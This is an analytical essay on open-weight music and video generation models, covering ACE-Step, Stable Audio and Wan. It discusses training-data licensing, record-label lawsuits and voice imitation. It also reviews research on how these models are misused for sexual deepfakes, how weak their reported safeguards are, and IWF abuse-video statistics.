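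Stability AI released the open model in June 2024. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that it was trained on 486,000 recordings from free libraries. It generated clips of up to 47 seconds, while the hosted Stable Audio 2.0 produced three-minute tracks. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) acknowledges that the choice of data may limit the model, especially for music, and describes it as better suited to open research. Stability AI published attributions for the training recordings and tested the model for memorisation, which Evans had not been able to do properly two years earlier.

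Ed Newton-Rex, who led the work on the hosted Stable Audio, resigned in November 2023. He objected to Stability AI telling the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted work without permission was fair use, not to the music model itself. In TNW's *He quit a GenAI leader in protest* (2023), he said that Stable Audio had been the best music generator for a couple of months, which he took as proof that licensed data was enough. By then the company was licensing music while defending the scraping of pictures. The most plausible explanation is that record companies and music publishers are better organised than photographers.

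Other large Western companies made similar choices. Meta trained MusicGen on 20,000 hours of licensed music, mostly instrumental, with vocals stripped from the data, and published the weights in June 2023. Google trained Magenta RealTime mainly on instrumental stock music and released its weights in 2025. Anyone could download these models, but none of them could produce a convincing song with vocals.

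### ACE-Step closes the gap

Two American start-ups, Suno and Udio, ran hosted services that could generate complete songs with lyrics by spring 2024. In *ACE-Step*, Gong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote that open models were competitive for text, images and video but lagged "considerably behind" in music. They blamed the shortage of large, well-labelled collections of songs with matching lyrics, the difficulty of modelling a song's structure and vocals together, and a lack of good tests. They wanted to build a "Stable Diffusion for Music", and trained their first version on about 1.8 million pieces, or 100,000 hours, of music.

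*ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) described a much better version of ACE-Step in February 2026. A language model first turns the user's request into a plan with lyrics, tempo, key and structure. A diffusion model then generates the sound.

The diffusion model works on a compressed version of the audio, as Stable Diffusion does with pictures. One second of high-quality stereo sound contains 48,000 × 2 = 96,000 values. The autoencoder reduces this to 25 sets of 64 numbers, or 1,600 values, a sixtieth as many. It compresses the sound wave itself, whereas version 1 used spectrograms, and the missing phase caused problems. Gong and colleagues also trained the diffusion model to finish in eight steps instead of 50, and the full system generates a song in less than ten seconds on a gaming card from 2020.

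They compared their model with hosted services and other open models. Coherence is a score out of 5 from an automatic song evaluator. The other two columns measure how well the music matches the requested style and lyrics.

| Model | Availability | Coherence | Style | Lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v5 | Hosted | 4.72 | 46.8 | 34.2 |
| Suno v4.5 | Hosted | 4.64 | 40.5 | 32.7 |
| Udio v1.5 | Hosted | 4.15 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
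| ACE-Step 1.5 | Open weights | 4.72 | 39.1 | 26.3 |
| HeartMuLa | Open weights | 4.68 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
| ACE-Step 1.0 | Open weights | 3.99 | 28.5 | 0.9 |
| YuE | Open weights | 3.01 | 26.8 | −4.6 |

ACE-Step 1.5 matched Suno v5 on coherence but followed instructions less well. In blind comparisons, listeners ranked it between Suno v4.5, released in May 2025, and v5, released that September. The best open music model was therefore probably five to nine months behind Suno, a slightly smaller gap than the one between open and hosted image models.

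The model's own developers produced these results. They scored style and lyrics with software they had built, and StepFun, the Chinese AI company that co-leads the project, organised the listening tests. HeartMuLa's similar coherence score is some evidence that ACE-Step 1.5 was not a fluke, although the same team ran that test too.

Gong and colleagues report that the model runs in less than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. But the version they tested has about 3.7 billion weights, counting only the planner and the diffusion model, and these take up 7.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. A 4-gigabyte card would therefore need a smaller planner, heavier compression, or software that moves parts of the model in and out of memory. Home users with better cards can run the whole model easily, and can also train a LoRA add-on on a few songs. Gong and colleagues present this as a way for musicians to capture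 their own style, but it can capture another musician's style equally well.

### Where did 27 million samples come from?

ACE-Step 1.5 was trained on about 27 million audio samples, 56 times as many as Stable Audio Open. Gong and colleagues explain in detail how they labelled and filtered the samples. They used Google's Gemini to describe 5 million of them, then trained their own models on those descriptions to label the rest. But their paper does not say where the recordings came from or whether they were licensed.

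The project's download page describes the data as a mixture of licensed, royalty-free and synthetic music, but outsiders have no list of tracks to check. The 27 million samples include 6 million tracks made by separating recordings into parts such as vocals and drums, so there are fewer songs than samples. The dataset is still very large for a licensed collection, and Stability AI, a competitor, says that rival open models either restrict commercial use or carry legal risks from unlicensed data.

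A developer willing to take that risk could easily find music to train on. According to OkayAfrica, The Atlantic investigated four publicly circulating datasets that together cover about 21.2 million copyrighted recordings. Three contain only descriptions and links to YouTube and Spotify, much as LAION-5B contained links to pictures. A song's presence in one of these datasets does not prove that any particular company trained on it.

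Stability AI released Stable Audio 3.0, a competitor to ACE-Step, in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks*, three of the four models have open weights, and the company says it trained all of them on licensed data. So by 2026, at least some music owners were willing to license recordings for a downloadable model. The larger of the two open music models produces tracks of more than six minutes, and Stability AI also published instructions for training LoRA add-ons. It kept the largest and best model for paying customers, as image companies do. The main limitation, according to Dubspot's *Stable Audio 3 Is Stability AI's Most Useful Audio Release Yet* (2026), is that the models produce no vocals or lyrics, so anyone who wants singing from an open model still has to use something like ACE-Step.

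### The record companies go to court

Music usually has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, often with different owners who can each sue. In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record groups, sued Suno and Udio for training on their recordings. Suno acknowledged in court that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings and that these presumably included the plaintiffs', but argued that this was fair use.

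Training was the obvious target for lawsuits because output is harder to challenge. American copyright in a recording does not prohibit a new recording that merely sounds like it, although a copied melody can still infringe the copyright in the composition. In GZERO Media's *A legal battle awaits AI songwriters*, the law professor Kristelia Garcia said that record companies would struggle to connect particular songs with particular outputs. However, *Can the music industry make AI the next Napster?* suggests that music may get stronger protection than pictures or text because of past rulings on sampling. In the best-known of these, an American appeals court held that using a piece of someone's recording without paying was an infringement.

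Garcia predicted that the record companies would settle in return for licences or shares, and several did. Universal and Warner settled with Udio in autumn 2025, and Warner settled with Suno in November. Dynamoi's *Licensed AI Music Models* listed an agreement between Sony and Udio as pending. But in May 2026 The Decoder reported that the American music industry was still suing both start-ups. In Germany, GEMA, the royalty collector that won the Munich case over song lyrics, is also suing Suno. It alleges that Suno trained on recordings of its members' songs and produces near-identical versions.

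The settlements depended on Suno and Udio hosting their models. Udio stopped letting users download their songs and began turning itself into a licensed service. Suno agreed to retire its existing models once licensed ones were ready. Record companies could not get either concession from the developer of an open model.

Perhaps for that reason, the well-known suits are all against hosted services. As of December 2026, no record company seems to have brought a prominent case against the developer of an open song model, though a smaller case, or one in a Chinese court, might have attracted little notice abroad. Money is probably another reason, since Suno can pay for licences, while a research group that gives its model away has little to offer a plaintiff. Sacra's *Udio Warner Licensed AI Music Deal* estimates that Suno's annual revenue had reached $300 million by February 2026.

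Stability AI avoided litigation with the record companies by working with them. It made agreements with Universal and Warner in late 2025 to develop tools for professional musicians, and both became shareholders.

### Imitating singers

Zach Evans thought music generators were less open to abuse than voice cloning. Creativity Squared's *Ep12 Zach Evans* quotes him as saying, "you could make bad music, but you could do that without A.I. too". That is a fair argument about marginal risk for instrumental music, but it is less convincing for songs, because a model that sings can copy a particular singer.

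The first version of ACE-Step has a speaker encoder that turns ten seconds of unaccompanied singing into 512 numbers, much as Chatterbox does with speech. Its developers list voice cloning as a feature. Version 1.5 can imitate a singer's tone from a reference recording without further training. Free software can separate vocals from the rest of a song, so the sample can come from any released song.

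Record companies have tried to use copyright against such imitations, with mixed results. In 2020 Jay-Z's company asked YouTube to remove AI imitations of him performing other people's songs, such as Billy Joel's "We Didn't Start the Fire". According to TechCrunch, YouTube took the videos down and then restored them because the requests were incomplete. In April 2023 streaming services removed "Heart on My Sleeve", an anonymous producer's song with imitations of Drake and the Weeknd, after Universal complained. Copyright is a poor fit for these cases because it does not protect a voice, and most singers do not have a major record company to complain for them.

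Imitating a musician's voice can cause more than financial harm. Ableton's *AI and Music-Making Part Two* describes how Roberto Nickson, a white man, made a video of himself rapping in an imitation of Kanye West's voice, which critics called "digital blackface". The article compares it with the long history of white performers profiting from black musicians' work. Some singers welcome imitation on their own terms. Grimes, for example, offered in 2023 to split the royalties from any successful song that used a copy of her voice. A hosted service could enforce such terms by checking for permission and sharing the revenue, but someone running ACE-Step at home can ignore them.

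Hawkins and colleagues counted the open add-ons that generate pictures of celebrities, but nobody seems to have counted those that imitate particular singers.

### Did copyright stop open music models?

Copyright probably delayed open music models without stopping them, and it clearly affected what Western companies published. Stability AI, Meta and Google all released weights trained on licensed or free music, and none of these models produces convincing vocals. American law helps to explain the companies' caution. Statutory damages usually start at $750 for each registered work, so at that rate a training set with a million infringing recordings would cost its developer $750 million.

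Open models that sing came mostly from China and Hong Kong. StepFun is based in Shanghai, and the comparison by Gong and colleagues also includes a model from Tencent and one led by a university in Hong Kong. Chinese developers might have led in open music even without copyright pressure on Western companies, since Chinese companies also publish most of the leading open image models, and no equivalent of the RIAA drove image generation out of the United States. Copyright therefore explains why Western companies left out singing better than it explains why Chinese developers were the ones to supply it.

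The delay was also partly technical. A song is much longer than a spoken sentence, its words have to fit the melody, and its chorus should be recognisable each time it returns. Suno and Udio solved these problems first partly because they trained on recordings that more cautious companies would not use.

Of the six conditions behind the release of Stable Diffusion, music now meets most, but two of them only for certain developers.

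| Release condition | Music in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Affordable training | Probably met; StepFun donated the computing, and training the autoencoder took 120 A100 chips, fewer than half as many as Stable Diffusion used |
| Large public dataset | Met for developers willing to use links to copyrighted songs; free collections are much smaller |
| Runs on home hardware | Met; ACE-Step 1.5 and two of the Stable Audio 3.0 music models |
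| Sponsor with something to gain | Met for ACE Studio and StepFun, but not for Suno |
| Nobody able to stop the release | Met in practice, although the threat of suits deterred some companies |
| Users who want to adapt the model | Met since Dance Diffusion in 2022 |

In music, the dataset condition and the legal one are closely connected. Stability AI could use LAION-5B in 2022 because photographers and artists had not yet sued anyone over an image generator. Music developers knew that record companies had sued Napster, so a public list of songs was of little use to a company with assets in the United States, though it was more useful to a developer that American record companies would find hard to sue.

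Suno's case shows how much the decision to release a model depends on its sponsor. In 2023, before it had a popular product, Suno published the weights of Bark, an audio model that could generate speech and occasionally singing. It has not published the weights of its song models. Its licences now oblige it to control what users do with the songs they make, so it would probably need the record companies' permission to publish one of these models.

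## Has video generation followed the same path?

Video generation has followed Stable Diffusion's path more closely than music generation has. Developers have published the weights of video models since 2023, and people began adapting them for sexual content almost immediately. The main difference is cost, since generating video at home takes a better graphics card than generating pictures. Alibaba, whose open video models became the most popular, has also offered its main new ones only as a hosted service since September 2025.

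### What a video model adds

A user could generate a film's frames one at a time with Stable Diffusion, but a striped shirt might have different stripes in each frame. A video model removes the noise from all the frames of a clip together, so it can match the shirt across frames.

This involves far more data. According to *Mixture of Video Experts*, the smaller version of Alibaba's Wan 2.2 makes up to five seconds of video at 24 frames a second, with 1,280 by 704 pixels in each frame. Before compression, that is

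120 × 1,280 × 704 × 3 ≈ 324 million values

or about 412 times as many as in one of Stable Diffusion's pictures. The autoencoder compresses the clip in time as well as in space, and Alibaba Cloud gives the overall reduction as a factor of 64. That leaves about 5.1 million values, compared with 16,384 for Stable Diffusion.

The computation needed to generate a clip grows faster than the clip's length. Models like Wan relate every position in the compressed clip to every other position, across all moments in the clip. A clip twice as long has twice as many positions but four times as many pairs to compare, which is one reason open models were long limited to clips of a few seconds.

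Wan 2.2's smaller version takes several minutes to make a five-second clip on one consumer graphics card. The larger version has 27 billion weights and uses about 14 billion of them at a time, which take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes each. The Decoder reported that Wan 2.2 could run on Nvidia's RTX 4090, but that gaming card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so its users have to compress the larger version or load it in pieces. Cui and colleagues say the image model Stable Diffusion XL needs 8 gigabytes of memory and Wan 2.1 needs 24, which they consider out of reach for many users. Hosted video is also expensive. A clip from Alibaba's Wan 2.7 series costs about 17 times as much as a picture.

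### The open releases, and Alibaba's retreat

In November 2023, Stability AI published Stable Video Diffusion, a model built on Stable Diffusion 2.1 that turns a picture into a few seconds of video. Lightricks released LTX-Video in November 2024, and Tencent released the larger HunyuanVideo the next month.

Alibaba followed with Wan 2.1 in February 2025 and Wan 2.2 that July, releasing the full weights of both under the permissive Apache licence. Alibaba Cloud counted 5.4 million downloads by the second release, and the newsletter AI Central later put the total for both versions at more than 30 million.

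Alibaba then stopped publishing its main video models. It offered Wan 2.5, which added sound, only as a hosted service, and charged developers 5 to 15 cents per second of video. More than 100 people supported a GitHub request for the weights, but Alibaba did not release them. Versions 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 were also hosted only. Wan 3.0 opened for public testing on 6 August 2026, according to 第一财经's *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测* (2026). Two weeks later Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to hosted models, checked Alibaba's 33 public collections of Wan code and weights and found no version number above 2.2. Alibaba still publishes side projects. Hugging Face's *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals*, a community post, lists a model from July 2026 that turns music into dance videos.

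Another Chinese company, MiniMax, launched its H3 model on 31 July 2026 and published the weights three days later. H3 makes clips of up to 15 seconds with stereo sound. It ranked first on Artificial Analysis's list for editing video with sound, ahead of Wan 2.7, as the technology site 智东西 reported in *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026). ComfyUI supported it from the first day.

MiniMax seems to have kept the most valuable parts of H3 private. The model generates video at 768p, then raises it to 2K. 中财网's *MiniMax H3开源驱动视频AI迈向生产力时代* (2026) summarises an analyst's view that the company opened the base model and reserved premium services for paying customers. The American start-up Pika did much the same in October, when it published its own version of H3. According to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026), the public weights produce video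 at up to 768p, with higher resolutions available only through Pika's hosted service. H3 has 33 billion weights, or 66 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it needs heavy compression to fit on a gaming card.

Open video models rank closer to the best hosted models than open image models do. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes a November ranking, based on Artificial Analysis's blind votes, in which at least one open model was in the top three for quality. The best open image model ranked 18th in September.

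The gap may soon narrow further. On 25 November the Chinese company Sand.ai launched MAGI-2, which took first place in Artificial Analysis's image-to-video ranking. 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026) reported that it had overtaken ByteDance's hosted Seedance 2.5 at about a tenth of the price, and that Sand.ai planned to publish the weights soon. However, IT之家 reported Seedance 2.5 in only seventh place on the rival site Arena in mid-November, so beating it does not necessarily make a model the best.

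### Is video repeating 2022?

Wan 2.1 became popular with people who make AI pornography in about 24 hours, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the events of 2022 are happening again, with a few capable and poorly protected open models becoming the main tools for sexual deepfake videos.

The researchers began with the general-purpose video models on Hugging Face that people had downloaded more than 10,000 times in the month before 8 October 2025. These belonged to ten families. The researchers then tried more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, most of which did not show how many results a search returned. They settled on six Reddit forums (three for AI art in general and three for sexual material), Civitai, and an archive of Civitai's models. For each family, they divided its share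 of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means the family had a larger share of the sexual results than of the others.

Each cell below gives the share of sexual results first and the share of other results second.

| Family | Reddit | Model variants, Civitai and archive | Videos, Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% / 15.8% | 62.0% / 41.2% | 94.1% / 90.6% |
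| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% / 24.0% | 7.8% / 8.8% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% / 8.7% | 15.9% / 23.7% | 4.9% / 3.3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 10.9% | 5.9% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 6.1% |
| Other six families together | 7.9% / 40.7% | 8.5% / 23.8% | under 0.1% / under 0.1% |

On Reddit, Wan's share of the sexual results was two and a half times its share of the non-sexual results, which suggests that people sought it out for sexual content. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of sexual videos and 91% of other videos, so its general popularity there is enough to explain its share of the sexual ones.

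The Civitai figures still support the claim that very few models account for most sexual videos, but they weaken the claim that people use Wan disproportionately for such videos. They also weaken the suggestion that poor safeguards drew these users to Wan, since they may simply have chosen the best open model available. The evidence on the other three families is also mixed, as only Wan had a ratio above 1 on all three measures. Even Wan's Reddit ratio is uncertain, because the study gives it as 2.54 in the main results and 1.39 in a footnote without explaining the difference.

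Search results are also an indirect measure of use. A result on Reddit may be a question or a complaint, and old posts stay in the count. Some model names are ambiguous, so searching an art forum for "Cosmos", Nvidia's model family, probably also finds pictures of galaxies. Kamachee and colleagues counted sexual content in general because searching for NCII would have raised legal and ethical problems. They assumed that a model's use for sexual content indicates its use for NCII.

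Cui and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by examining the videos themselves. The 4chan board they studied in early 2026 had 8,203 videos, about a third of all the abusive material they identified. Their detector checked five frames from each video and attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo, the next most common model. Stable Video Diffusion can therefore have produced no more than 7.3%, although it had the most sexual search results on Reddit a few months earlier. Wan's lead seems well supported, but search results are a poor guide to how much the other models are used.

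The detector cannot distinguish open versions of Wan from hosted ones, but many of the videos probably came from the open versions, judging by their length. Most lasted between 5.06 and 8.06 seconds, and Wan 2.1's standard clip is 5.06 seconds long (81 frames at 16 frames a second).

The targets were private individuals in 60% of the videos and 53% of the images. Cui and colleagues say this is because a video model can work from a single photograph, whereas many of the images relied on add-ons trained on one celebrity. Civitai's ban on models of real people therefore probably does less to prevent abusive videos than abusive images.

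### What the developers report about safeguards

Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences for the ten families and wrote to all the developers. Only CogVideoX's replied.

| Safeguard | Families whose developers report it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from the training data | Wan, in one sentence; CogVideoX, by email and without details |
| Concept erasure or resistance to fine-tuning | None |
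| Testing whether the model produces sexual content | Cosmos; CogVideoX, by email and without details |
| Repeating such tests after fine-tuning | None |
| Staged release | None |
| Prohibiting NCII in the licence | Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Cosmos |

The most common safeguard is a licence term, which does little to restrain someone running a model at home. The developers may have used other safeguards that they did not report, but outsiders cannot assess those. Kamachee and colleagues may also have missed some that were reported, because they read only documents in English and several of the companies are Chinese.

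A brief assurance about training data is worth little, as Alibaba's Wan 2.1 shows. Alibaba wrote one sentence saying it had filtered inappropriate content out of all the model's training data, without giving a cut-off or an error rate, yet Wan became the leading tool for abusive videos. The filter may have been loose, or users may have fine-tuned the content back in.

A developer could stage a release by first offering the model as a hosted service and watching how people misuse it. MiniMax left only three days between launching H3 and publishing its weights, fewer than the twelve days Stability AI left in 2022.

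### A rise of 26,362 per cent

In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation reported that the number of realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it had found had risen by 26,362% in a year. Kamachee and colleagues quote the percentage without the counts behind it, which are 13 videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025:

(3,440 − 13) / 13 ≈ 263.6, or about 26,362%

The 3,440 videos are serious in themselves, but the percentage increase is so large mainly because analysts found so few in 2024. If they had found 26 that year, the increase would have been about 13,100%.

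The charity's combined total for AI images and videos rose by only 14% in 2025. If it counted both years the same way, still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600 while videos increased. Analysts then found more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

These counts do not show how many of the videos came from open models. The increase followed the release of HunyuanVideo and Wan, so open weights may have contributed, but hosted video models also improved greatly in 2025.

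### Is the cat out of the bag?

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on a developer's next model would achieve nothing because anyone can already download Wan 2.2. They rely mainly on a comparison with online piracy. They cite the rise in legal sales after search engines removed pirate links, and research which found that just ranking pirate sites lower moved people towards legal sources.

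They also argue that early decisions have lasting effects. LAION-5B circulated for more than two years before its cleaned version appeared, and people still use models trained on the original. An unprotected release can also attract a community devoted to getting around safeguards and make abuse seem normal. If most developers protected their models, lawmakers could more easily target the people who deliberately remove the protection.

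The 4chan evidence weakens the comparison with piracy. A small obstacle deters someone who has to overcome it himself, but on the board, people who cannot make abusive videos ask others to. A small group of active providers sustains the board, and the most prolific made 780 of the 24,105 images and videos. A safeguard that stops a typical teenager doesn't protect his classmate if he can send her photograph to one of these providers. Hosting sites and police may do more good by focusing on these providers, though they are anonymous.

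Even so, the argument is weak for a model that is clearly better than those already available, as with image models. Wan 2.2's smaller version makes five seconds of silent video, while H3 makes 15 seconds with sound. If every open model after Wan 2.2 had strong safeguards, many abusers would have to stay with Wan 2.2 or put considerable work into altering a newer model. MAGI-2 could be a clear improvement on the available models if Sand.ai publishes it.

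### The release conditions for video

Of the six conditions that made the 2022 release possible, affordable training is the hardest for video to meet. A hobbyist could hardly train a competitive video model for close to the $1,600 that a speech model cost. Alibaba, Tencent and Nvidia can easily afford the training, but smaller companies such as Lightricks and Sand.ai have also paid for it, so the cost has not limited open video models to the largest companies.

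The models' memory requirements make them hard to run on home hardware, but users have found ways to make it easier. Cui and colleagues found a general guide to Wan 2.1 that cut the time for one clip on consumer hardware from 50 minutes to 5. Lightricks' newest open model, LTX-2.5, can be much faster on a powerful server. In *Taking Trainium3 to the Track* (Corvoysier, 2026), it made a ten-second clip with sound in 22 to 23 seconds on half of an Amazon machine.

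Public collections of captioned video clips exist, but it is unclear how much the leading developers depend on them. Alibaba did not disclose Wan 2.2's training data, so outsiders cannot search it for abuse material the way Thiel searched LAION-5B.

Lawsuits from rights holders have not prevented open releases. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in September 2025 over its hosted video generator, and the company published H3's weights less than a year later. Civitai hosts many variants of the models, and Pika has its own version of H3, so both users and companies clearly want to adapt them.

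A company can quickly lose interest in releasing its models openly. Alibaba began withholding its main video models seven months after publishing Wan 2.1. MiniMax and Sand.ai may do the same once they have enough paying customers, but so far, each time one company has stopped publishing its models, another has been ready to publish.
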